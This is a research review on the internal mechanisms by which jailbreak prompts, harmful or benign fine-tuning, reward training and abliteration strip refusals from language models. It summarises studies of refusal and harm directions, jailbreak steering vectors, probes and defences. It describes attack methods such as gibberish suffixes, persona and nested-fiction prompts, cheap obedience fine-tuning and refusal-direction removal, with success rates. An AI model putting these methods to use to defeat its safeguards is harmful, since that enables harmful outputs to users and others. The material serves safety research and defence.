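If only the model's refusal varies, and not the harmfulness of the request, the resulting vector is different. Joad and colleagues compared benign requests that Gemma wrongly refused with benign requests that it answered, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual refusal direction. The same comparison for harmful requests gave about 0.47. A large part of the usual direction therefore seems to reflect the harmfulness of the request.

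Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, and most clearly at different tokens. They first found that models refused much less often when the chat template tokens after the user's request were removed. This suggested that refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the request.

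*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* compares models' mistakes with two reference groups: harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. At the last token of the request, the model's internal representations of harmful requests it answered were closer to those of the refused harmful requests, and its representations of harmless requests it refused were closer to those of the answered harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, requests were instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. The last token of the request was the only one of the neighbouring tokens tested that sorted both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

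Grouping alone doesn't show whether activations at the end of the prompt track refusal or the model's judgement of harm, because a model might answer a harmful request after misjudging it as harmless. Zhao and colleagues therefore extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt, and tested the effect of each. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so the refusals also didn't show whether the directions have different roles.

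The researchers reversed the usual meaning of "No", so that it marked a request as harmless instead of refusing it. They gave the model a user's request and asked whether it could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", which suggests that the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

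That is strong evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. When the request was to make a bomb, the unsteered model answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". The direction evidently pushes the model towards negative words, so it would produce a "No" about the cake whatever the model had concluded about harm. In a comment on the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replied that the direction might indeed work at this shallow level, by eliciting the tokens a model uses to refuse.

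The separation between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B are closely aligned around layer 12 and increasingly different in the late layers. All five model families they tested had a similar four-way structure, with separate harm and refusal directions for the prompt and for the reply. Arditi and colleagues found their best refusal direction for the closely related Llama 3 8B at layer 12 too, so ablating it may have removed some of the model's information about harm along with its tendency to refuse.

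If a model can register harm and still comply, some jailbreaks should leave the harm signal in place. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some types. A detector built on the harm signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of successful jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe content.

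### Does every route have to switch off refusal?

The case for refusal as the shared mechanism can look almost like a matter of logic:

1. A safety-trained model gives a harmful answer only when its refusal signal is low.
2. All four routes produce harmful answers that a refusal would have prevented.
3. All four routes must therefore lower the refusal signal.
4. Routes that lower the same signal work through the same mechanism.

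A good deal of evidence supports the claim that harmful answers require a low refusal signal. Ablating the refusal direction gets harmful answers from many models, and adding it makes them refuse even harmless requests, such as questions about yoga. But Chua and colleagues report an apparent exception. They measured Llama 3.1 8B's activations on jailbreak prompts that had succeeded. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal and kept the harm signal, which fits the claim. Prompts that reworded the request suppressed the harm signal instead and left the refusal signal active. This result conflicts with the statement in the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress refusal, but the pattern held across the layers where the harm and refusal directions are separate. With both kinds of prompt, the two signals were strong again while the model was writing its harmful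 answer, yet it kept writing, so a high refusal signal at that stage evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Emergent misalignment is a bigger problem for the argument because it shows up on harmless questions, where there is no refusal to switch off. The argument could still hold if the refusal direction also keeps dangerous suggestions out of ordinary answers, but then removing it should make a model produce them unprompted. Arditi and colleagues report that, in preliminary tests, removing the direction didn't seem to change a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, did fall in every model, from 51.7 to 48.3 in Llama 3 8B. But many of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, where refusal could play a part, and a drop of a few points is far from broad misalignment.

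*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions vary with the type of harm, while refusal directions are more alike across types. It conjectures that training a model to accept one type of harmful request could therefore weaken its refusal of the others, and leaves this idea for future work. This would explain how harmful compliance spreads from one subject to the next, but not why models give harmful answers to harmless questions.

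Routes that lower the same signal can do so in different ways. The adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B drew certain attention heads away from the harmful words. Abliteration can leave those heads attending to the harmful words but stops them from writing the result along the refusal direction. A jailbreak that disguises the harm may keep the model from detecting it, so the signal never rises. All three can produce the same low reading. Turning the heads' attention back to the request would help against the suffix but not in the abliterated model.

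The argument is therefore strongest when limited to harmful requests. Many attacks that get a model to comply with such requests weaken refusal at some point, so refusal is a useful place to intervene and, in some altered models, to repair. The argument does not settle how each attack weakens refusal. A missing refusal is also not enough to produce harmful text, because the model needs weights that can write it. Jailbreaks, backdoors, fine-tuning and emergent misalignment could share those weights even if only some of them involve refusal.

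## Do different jailbreak prompts work in the same way?

Jailbreaks are easier to compare with backdoors or fine-tuning if they have something in common inside the model. The prompts themselves have little in common. Some give the model a persona, some recast the request as a poem or code, and some append a gibberish suffix. Two studies tested whether they work alike inside the model and reached opposite conclusions.

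### One vector that undoes many jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well on a given model, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the difference between the model's mean activations on 282 requests with and without the jailbreak. They measured the activations in a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction. They then subtracted the vector at every token while the model ran on up to 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, to test whether it would refuse.

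Every attack in this test had worked before steering, so the starting success rate was 100%. The table shows the average success rate after steering in six of the seven models. The middle column shows the results for jailbreak vectors after Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from them.

| Model | Jailbreak vector | Same vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
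| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 35.4% | 85.3% |

A vector built from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too. Even the vector built from gibberish suffixes stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary English. In the seventh model, Llama 3.2 3B, 14% of attacks still worked. The Llama results are based on only 37 to 50 attacks per model, because few jailbreaks succeeded on those models.

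The vectors also point in similar directions, with average cosines between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four models that were easier to jailbreak. Two control vectors, one for translating requests into Italian and one for happiness, had much lower cosines with the jailbreak vectors. But when Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors, the cosines barely fell, while the vectors became much worse at stopping attacks in every model except MPT. Much of the similarity therefore seems to have little to do with why the vectors transfer. It might partly come from the extra text that most jailbreaks add around a request. The Italian control doesn't test for this, because translating a request adds no such text.

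Some of the drop in jailbreak success may also come from damage to the model. A random vector of the same length stopped between 15% and 43% of attacks. Subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points, and Qwen is the model in which transfer looked almost perfect. Damage can't explain the whole drop, since models steered with jailbreak vectors mostly gave clear refusals, while those steered with random vectors sometimes gave off-topic answers. But the test used only harmful requests, so a vector that made a model refuse everything would have done just as well.

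Similar evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) describes a defence that removes the shift along a jailbreak direction. Directions estimated from two other datasets worked about as well as the original one, with success rates within 1.7 percentage points. Directions also transferred between kinds of harm, such as from financial harm to violence, but this could happen even with a single attack method.

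### Probes that fail on an unfamiliar jailbreak

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues argue that different jailbreaks exploit different features. They built a dataset of 10,800 attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and ran it on five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They then trained probes on the activations at the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Half the examples were successes, so guessing would score 50%.

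The probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two when tested on new attempts using jailbreak methods they had been trained on. To test unfamiliar methods, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful methods, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and many probes scored below the 50% or so expected by chance. A score well below 50% suggests that the patterns associated with success under the nine methods were associated with failure under the tenth.

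These scores are less certain for the models that are hard to jailbreak. The best method worked on 14% of requests to Llama 3.2 3B, or about 42 out of 300, so there were few successes to train the probes on. Transfer was consistently better in Ministral 8B, where the best method worked more than 90% of the time. Kirch and colleagues point out that this model has no explicit safety fine-tuning, but the larger number of successes to train on could also explain the difference.

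Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model. The most effective probes were small neural networks, which don't supply a single direction to add, so the researchers adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction moved towards "success" or "failure". On 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak, pushing towards success in the best case nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and pushing towards failure lowered it. The probes must therefore have picked up something about compliance in general, which is in tension with the claim that the features belong to particular attacks. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features their probes didn't capture.

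### How both results can be true

Suppose a model refuses whenever H − C is above 0.5, where H is how strongly it registers harm and C is how strongly the prompt pushes it to answer. A plain harmful request has H = 1 and C = 0, so the model refuses. One attack lowers H by disguising the harm, while another raises C by pressuring the model to answer.

| Attempt | H | C | H − C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
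| Disguise that works | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Answers |
| Disguise that fails | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Refuses |
| Pressure that works | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Answers |
| Pressure that fails | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Refuses |

A probe trained on disguises learns to predict success when H is low. Under pressure H is always 1, so the probe always predicts failure and is right half the time. Steering with the disguise vector still transfers perfectly to pressure. A disguise that works lowers H by 0.8, so subtracting its vector raises H by 0.8. The pressure attempt that had succeeded then has H − C = 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, and the model refuses, even though pressure never changed H.

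Ball and colleagues may have intervened at a point that many jailbreaks eventually affect, while Kirch and colleagues looked for a common sign of success before the answer began. This difference doesn't fully explain why the probes failed, because a probe trained on both attacks could learn H − C itself, and Kirch and colleagues' probes had nine methods to learn from. Averaging over layers may have blurred a signal present in only a few. Some jailbreaks also succeed only after the model has started writing, so a probe on the last token of the prompt could miss them.

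To separate the two readings, experimenters could take successful jailbreaks and restore the harm signal to its level on the plain request, at one layer after another, then do the same separately for the refusal signal. For each jailbreak, they would record the earliest restoration that brings back the refusal. If all jailbreaks share a cause, the same early restoration should work on all of them. If they start differently and converge later, early restorations should work on some methods and later ones on all. Experimenters should restore the original level rather than add a fixed amount, because adding 0.8 to H in the example also stops the pressure attack. Ball and colleagues subtracted a vector of fixed length, which is closer to adding a fixed amount.

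*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) presents LOCA, a method that searches for the smallest set of interpretable changes that makes a model refuse one particular jailbroken request. If the sets for different jailbreak methods largely matched, that would be much better evidence of a shared cause than a single vector that stops them all.

### From the first layers to the written answer

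In an early study, *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) concluded that jailbreaks disrupt refusal in the middle layers. They trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations and found that these could tell harmful from normal requests after a few layers, even in models without safety training. They concluded that models learn about harm in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, and that safety training links this knowledge to refusal. They then decoded middle-layer activations into words. In safety-trained models, harmful requests produced words of refusal, while jailbroken requests produced a mixture of words or openings such as "Sure".

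They took this to mean that the early layers still detect the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but the jailbreak stops this from leading to refusal. Their classifiers sorted prompts into normal, harmful and jailbroken with about 98% accuracy after three layers of Llama 2 7B. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because jailbreaks contain odd templates and gibberish, so a classifier can identify one by its form even if the model hasn't detected any harm.

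To test the middle layers, Zhou and colleagues replaced a harmful request's activation at layer 23 with one from a normal request while the model chose its first word. Harmful answers rose from 11% to 79% in Vicuna 7B, but only from 0% to 2% in Llama 2 7B. Disruption at that point can therefore make a weakly protected model answer harmful requests, but the experiment doesn't show whether jailbreaks cause the same disruption.

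*JailbreakScope* trained probes only on harmful and harmless prompts, then applied them to prompts from seven jailbreak methods in five Llama and Vicuna models. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as harmless. This need not contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a jailbreak can look both unusual and harmless. In later layers, the results varied more by method. In Llama 2 7B, prompts that nested the request in fiction were still classified as harmless in the final layers, while prompts that another model had reworded were classified as harmful there but often worked anyway.

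He and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that contribute most directly to refusing words such as "Sorry" or agreeing words such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 stood out for refusal and one in layer 26 for agreement. The table shows the output of both heads under five of the attacks. A value of 1 is the refusal head's usual output on a harmful request, or the agreement head's usual output on a harmless one.

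| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG (gibberish suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR (reworded by another model) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | 0.76 | 0.02 |

Jailbreaks affect Llama 2 7B in different ways, according to figures from He and colleagues. GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head's output unchanged and raise agreement almost to its normal level. GPTFuzz mostly lowers refusal, while DeepInception lowers refusal and raises agreement. These results don't support the paper's claim that all the jailbreaks do both. The same attack can also behave differently in another model. GPTFuzz lowers the refusal head's output to 0.16 in Llama 2 13B but leaves it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B. It is surprising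 that GCG doesn't affect the refusal head in Llama 2 7B, because a gibberish suffix drew refusal heads' attention away from the harmful words in Qwen 1.8B. But He and colleagues measured only each head's direct effect on the output words, so a suffix could still be acting on earlier heads that affect the output through later layers.

Across all the jailbreaks, prompts that scored as more harmless on the probes also shifted these heads further, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 depending on the model. Some correlation is expected, because He and colleagues used the probes' directions to choose the words they used to score the heads.

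They also followed some answers token by token. Under a DeepInception prompt, the refusal head's output stayed low throughout. Under an AutoDAN prompt, the head was active at first and the model began to refuse, but then the head's output fell and the model answered. A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt might well predict that the AutoDAN attack would fail.

Other attacks seem to rely on more specialised components. *ASGuard* (2025) studies a jailbreak that changes the tense of the request, and traces its effect to attention heads that process tense. A probe on one such head in Llama 3.1 identified the tense with 77% accuracy. The paper argues that the model still detects the harm but doesn't refuse. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) attributes another attack to competition between heads that support refusal and heads that promote continuing the text.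 It does not establish whether role-play or gibberish suffixes work that way.

Chua and colleagues found that persona prompts lower the refusal signal and reworded prompts lower the harm signal. They also tested requests disguised as code, which lowered both signals to levels much like those of harmless prompts. Both signals recovered while Llama 3.1 8B was writing its answer, but less than under the other two attacks.

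Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives the most detailed trace of a single jailbreak. The prompt got Claude 3.5 Haiku to spell out a dangerous word from coded pieces, which hid the harm at first because the plain word wasn't in the request. Once the model had written the word and begun to answer, features that keep a sentence grammatical competed with features that trigger refusal, which delayed the refusal until the sentence was finished.

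Anthropic researchers later traced a variant that failed. The request was only about detecting bombs, and the model answered it when it was written in the original coded form but refused the variant. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, a group of features that favoured the word "making" also became inactive, and the model continued with "bomb detection", a topic it doesn't normally refuse. They concluded that this refusal had a different trigger from the ones in the original work. So even close variants of one prompt can involve different internal steps.

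### Why identically trained models have different weaknesses

Which jailbreaks work on a model also depends on chance differences in training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with three models pretrained on each of 25 datasets. The three differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Two copies of each model then went through the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models with 1 billion weights each. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse.

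Two models from the same pretraining run had failure rates across prompts that correlated at 0.98. For models from different runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.81, barely above the 0.78 for models trained on different data. Repeating a run with its original seed raised it only to 0.84, apparently because tiny variations in the chips' arithmetic add up over training. The best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for a model from another run on the same data in only 27% of cases, compared with 67% when only the safety training was repeated. A model's overall failure rate depended more on its data.

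The automated judge overcounted non-refusals, labelling 55% of a sample as non-refusals, compared with 30% for human reviewers. When humans labelled the answers from four of the models, agreement was still closer within a pretraining run than between runs. This difference in agreement also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights, but nobody has run the same test on large models.

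Chang and colleagues then looked at the refusal direction in 12 models from three pretraining runs on the same data. Removing a model's own direction raised its failure rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94% on average. Directions from the same run were nearly parallel, with a mean cosine of 0.95, but those from different runs were almost perpendicular, at −0.02. Removing a direction taken from another run had almost no effect.

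That changed when they rotated the borrowed direction to match the model, after lining up the two models' activations on the same instructions. Removing the rotated direction had, on average, 90% of the effect of removing the model's own, and it passed their preset test in 11 of 12 models. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched instructions, the effect was only 4%. So the runs appear to use similar refusal signals in different coordinates. The match isn't exact, because directions that lined up better with the model's own didn't reliably work better.

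Finally, Chang and colleagues tested whether this signal explains why the models fail on different prompts. For each jailbreak prompt, they set the strength of one model's refusal signal to match that of a model from another run, using the first model's own direction. The correlation between the two models' failure rates rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, about halfway to the 0.98 found within a run. Giving the same strengths to the wrong prompts made the models' failure rates less similar. The refusal signal therefore accounts for about half of the difference in which jailbreaks work, and the rest must come from something this edit didn't change.

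Researchers comparing jailbreaks with backdoors, fine-tuning or emergent misalignment should use models from the same pretraining run. Otherwise, a refusal direction from one model and a direction from a backdoored model could have a cosine near zero even if they had the same function. Researchers should also test several jailbreaks. If they tested only GCG on Llama 2 7B, a backdoor that silenced the refusal head would seem to use a different mechanism from jailbreaks, even though DeepInception nearly silences that head too.

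## Safety lost through fine-tuning, reward training and weight edits

Fine-tuning can remove the refusals that a jailbreak prompt has to get past each time. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that this takes little training. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the share of answers that got the highest harmfulness score before and after fine-tuning.

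| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples teaching obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and Llama 2 needed only five weight updates. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged the obedience examples. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions with helpful answers, which people use to make models more useful. Larger learning rates, which change the weights more at each update, generally worsened the loss of safety.

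Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless data might do this because the model forgets its safety training, or because learning to be more helpful conflicts with refusing. They didn't test either idea, but they suspected that safety training makes only surface-level changes to a model.

### Safety training that stops after a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) developed that suspicion into a theory in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave the same harmful answers to safety-trained models and their base versions, and compared the two versions' predictions for each token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

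The probability of a harmful answer, with tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If safety training pushes the first factor close to zero, the product is close to zero even if the second factor is as high as in the base model. Such a model looks safe as long as it chooses its own first word. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. Conversely, the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests, but only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with an apology and a refusal.

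Changes to a response's opening words are a good explanation for why so many different attacks succeed, and this explanation doesn't require the attacks to share a mechanism. An adversarial suffix, a role-play prompt and a fine-tuning run can each change the opening words through a different internal mechanism. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the first tokens more than later ones, and raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates.

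To test the theory, they changed the training objective to keep the model's probabilities for the first five tokens near their original values. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat then gave harmful answers to 4.6% of requests instead of 88.9%. The rate was 8.1% instead of 79.5% after training on obedience examples, and 10.9% instead of 90.9% for a backdoor with its trigger present. The same protection therefore reduced harmful answers after three kinds of training, though this doesn't show that all three use the same parts of the model. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* describes a more selective version of this defence, which holds the model's confidence steady only on safety-related tokens.

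The same researchers also trained Llama 2 to refuse even when its response had begun harmfully. Starting its response with five harmful tokens then worked 2.8% of the time, and the success rate of gibberish suffixes on one test set fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, so fine-tuning can undo more than the safety training of the first few words.

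### Two fine-tuning attacks that do different damage

Fine-tuning seems to change more than a model's opening words, because fine-tuned models can still produce unsafe text after being given the start of a refusal. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested two copies of Llama 2 7B Chat, one fine-tuned on ten harmful examples and the other on the ten obedience examples from 2023. Both scored about 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness. Starting the reply with 50 tokens of a refusal reduced how often they produced unsafe text by only about half. The obedience-trained copy was generally worse at sticking to the refusal.

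The two copies also differ internally. Leong and colleagues built a probe for each layer of the original model from the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the prompt. In the original, the probes separated the two kinds of request well from about layer 14 of 32 onward. They did almost as well in the obedience-trained copy. In the copy trained on harmful examples, they worked at first, but their accuracy dropped sharply after layer 19.

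The two copies also differed in the MLP blocks just before and after that point. In the copy trained on harmful examples, blocks in roughly layers 18 to 23 suppressed refusing words such as "Sorry". The obedience training barely changed those blocks' effect on refusing words. In both copies, late attention modules and a final MLP block strongly promoted agreeing words. It seems that the harmful examples weakened the refusal signal partway through the network, while the obedience examples left it in place and outweighed it later.

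Leong and colleagues interpret the drop after layer 19 as damage to the model's ability to recognize harm. It may instead be damage to refusal, because Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the prompt reflect whether the model is about to refuse. They also found that fine-tuning on harmful requests barely changes the harm signal at the end of the request itself. Under either interpretation, fine-tuning one model on each of two small training sets made it equally harmful through different internal changes, so fine-tuning is too broad a category to have a single mechanism.

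### Supervised training, reward training and abliteration compared

Kabir and Tiganj provide the closest thing to a matched comparison of weight changes. They altered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. Supervised training taught the models to imitate harmful answers to 64 harmful requests. Reward training used 64 requests from the same source, and a judge model gave higher scores to replies that violated a safety policy more severely. Abliteration removed the refusal direction from the weights.

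All six altered models scored near the maximum of 5 for harmfulness on two standard test sets, but their other abilities differed widely. In the table, the first column of figures shows the share of a separate pool of harmful requests that each model answered. The other columns show scores on tests of school maths, coding, following instructions and avoiding common misconceptions.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Maths | Coding | Instructions | Truthfulness |
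|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 23.6% | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen, reward | 74.4% | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen, abliterated | 68.7% | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen, supervised | 67.3% | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama, original | 23.3% | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| Llama, reward | 80.7% | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama, abliterated | 77.6% | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 50.8 |
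| Llama, supervised | 46.0% | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 41.4 |

Supervised training ruined Llama's maths and coding, while reward training and weight edits left both nearly unchanged. Reward training did lower Llama's truthfulness score by ten points. The three altered Llamas are also less alike in harmfulness than their near-maximum scores suggest, because the first column shows that the supervised version answered far fewer of these requests than the other two.

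Kabir and Tiganj then asked the models to rate how far each harmful request broke a safety policy and how strongly an assistant should refuse it. The reward-trained models gave ratings close to the original models', so they could apparently still recognize harmful requests even though they answered them. The supervised models' ratings collapsed. Abliteration degraded the ratings somewhat in Qwen and hardly at all in Llama.

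The supervised result is hard to interpret because a model that solves 2.4% of school maths problems might fail any multiple-choice questionnaire, however well it represents harm internally. Asking the same models to rate requests on a quality unrelated to harm, such as difficulty, would show how much of the collapse is specific to safety.

Another test added an instruction to consider whether the request was unsafe before answering. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reward-trained models respond strongly to this and supervised ones hardly at all, because only reward-trained models still recognise harm. The scores support this for Qwen but not for Llama. With the instruction, the harmfulness score fell from 5.00 to 1.00 in the reward-trained Qwen and from 4.8 to 4.1 in the supervised one. In Llama, it fell from 5.00 to 2.70 and from 4.9 to 2.5, so the supervised model improved slightly more.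 The damaged Llama might have produced harmless nonsense in response to the longer prompt, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell.

#### How far the models moved, and whether they can be repaired

Reward training changed the models' activations least, as measured by both CKA and RSA, and mostly in later layers. Supervised training changed them most, starting in early layers. Abliteration resembled reward training in Qwen, but in Llama it changed activations in much earlier layers.

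The learning rates, 0.0001 for supervised training and 0.000001 for reward training, may explain a good part of this difference. Both runs used AdamW, a standard optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step, so three supervised steps at the full rate could move a weight about as far as 300 steps of reward training. Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the training settings weren't fully matched and may account for some of the difference. They had trouble finding a fair stopping point because stopping supervised training early left compliance too low and continuing did more damage.

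The repair experiment bears most directly on mechanism. Let v be the original model's refusal direction, with length 1, and α the altered model's activation along it. If α₀ is the original model's value on the same prompt, the repaired activation is

h′ = h + λ(α₀ − α)v

At λ = 1 this restores the original value, and a larger λ overshoots it. Kabir and Tiganj tried many layers and values of λ and kept the best result. In both families, the repair strongly restored refusals after abliteration, partly after reward training, and essentially not at all after supervised training.

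The repair is almost guaranteed to work after abliteration because it puts back what the edit removed, but its success does confirm that the later layers still respond to the refusal signal. Reward training had left much more of the signal in place than abliteration had, so there was less to restore. For example, if α₀ were 10 and reward training had left α at 8, the repair at λ = 1 would add only 2 units. Something after the refusal signal, or alongside it, must be helping to produce the harmful answers.

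Restoring the signal didn't help the supervised models, even though they had lost more of it. Their later layers may no longer turn the signal into a refusal. Fine-tuning may also have rotated the refusal direction, so the repair pushed along the wrong one, as happened when Chang and colleagues used directions from other training runs.

#### Reward training teaches a general yes

Reward training seems to have taught the models to agree to almost anything. On a test that asks about things that don't exist, the original Llama accepted the false premise 16.0% of the time, the abliterated one 12.5% and the reward-trained one 97.0%. Kabir and Tiganj then gave the reward-trained model 50 more steps of training that rewarded it for admitting what it couldn't do. It then accepted the false premise only 2.0% of the time, but it still answered 75.6% of harmful requests, down from 80.7%. So training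 can nearly eliminate this habit with little effect on harmful compliance. The differences were smaller in Qwen, partly because the original model already accepted the false premise 60.8% of the time.

Reward training also generalised widely from narrow data. Models each trained on eight requests from a single category of harm, such as deception, averaged about 4.6 out of 5 across 16 categories, although the one trained on privacy requests generalised less fully. The trained models resembled each other more than the original model. This is evidence that reward training produces a shared change, but the models also had the same starting point and judge, which would make them alike anyway.

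These experiments cover two fairly small models and were not repeated, so they don't show how much the results vary by chance. The contrast between abliteration and reward training is better supported than the contrast with supervised training, because both methods left most abilities intact but differed in how much of the refusal signal remained. Supervised training may be a third kind of failure, or it may just have done more damage at that learning rate. Telling these apart would require experiments with gentler training.

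### What harmless data changes

Gentler supervised training can remove many refusals without the broad damage seen in Kabir and Tiganj's supervised models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from the same two families on harmless data. They first gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, after which it answered none of the harmful requests in their test. Updating all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples made it answer 85.7% of those requests and cut its general knowledge score from 66.5 to 52.5. Using LoRA on 5,000 examples made it answer 58.8%, with a knowledge score of 64.5.

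Guo and colleagues argue that the model still represents harm but no longer uses this information to refuse. They decoded each layer's activations into words and found that, after fine-tuning on harmless data, refusing words still became more likely in later layers, but agreeing words became more likely in earlier layers and by a larger amount. This resembles what Leong and colleagues saw after obedience training, where the refusal signal remained but was outweighed.

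They also conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the drop in preference for refusing words, but their evidence for this is weaker. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the preference. However, that activation already contains everything the earlier layers contributed to the first word, so copying it would restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage had occurred.

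They also found that starting the reply with a refusal lowered harmful answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. They take this as a sign that safety-related representations survived. But in the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, base models with no safety training also continued a refusal safely, so the drop may not depend on such representations. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%, but this doesn't show that the representations survived either, because the model could have learnt to refuse afresh.

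#### The harm signal survives in 138 models

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that tested the harm signal directly. It used five harmless datasets to make 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. Training on general instruction data usually caused a rise this large, while training on maths and medical questions almost never did.

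They trained probes for harmfulness on each original model and then applied the same probes, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. To measure how well a probe still worked, they used

d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / standard deviation

and divided d′ in the fine-tuned model by d′ in the original, so 1 means no loss. The table gives median values for models whose refusals weakened and models whose refusals held.

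| Probe | End of request: weakened | End of request: held | End of prompt: weakened | End of prompt: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original harm probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harm probe retrained on each model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Original harm probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Original probe for long requests | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

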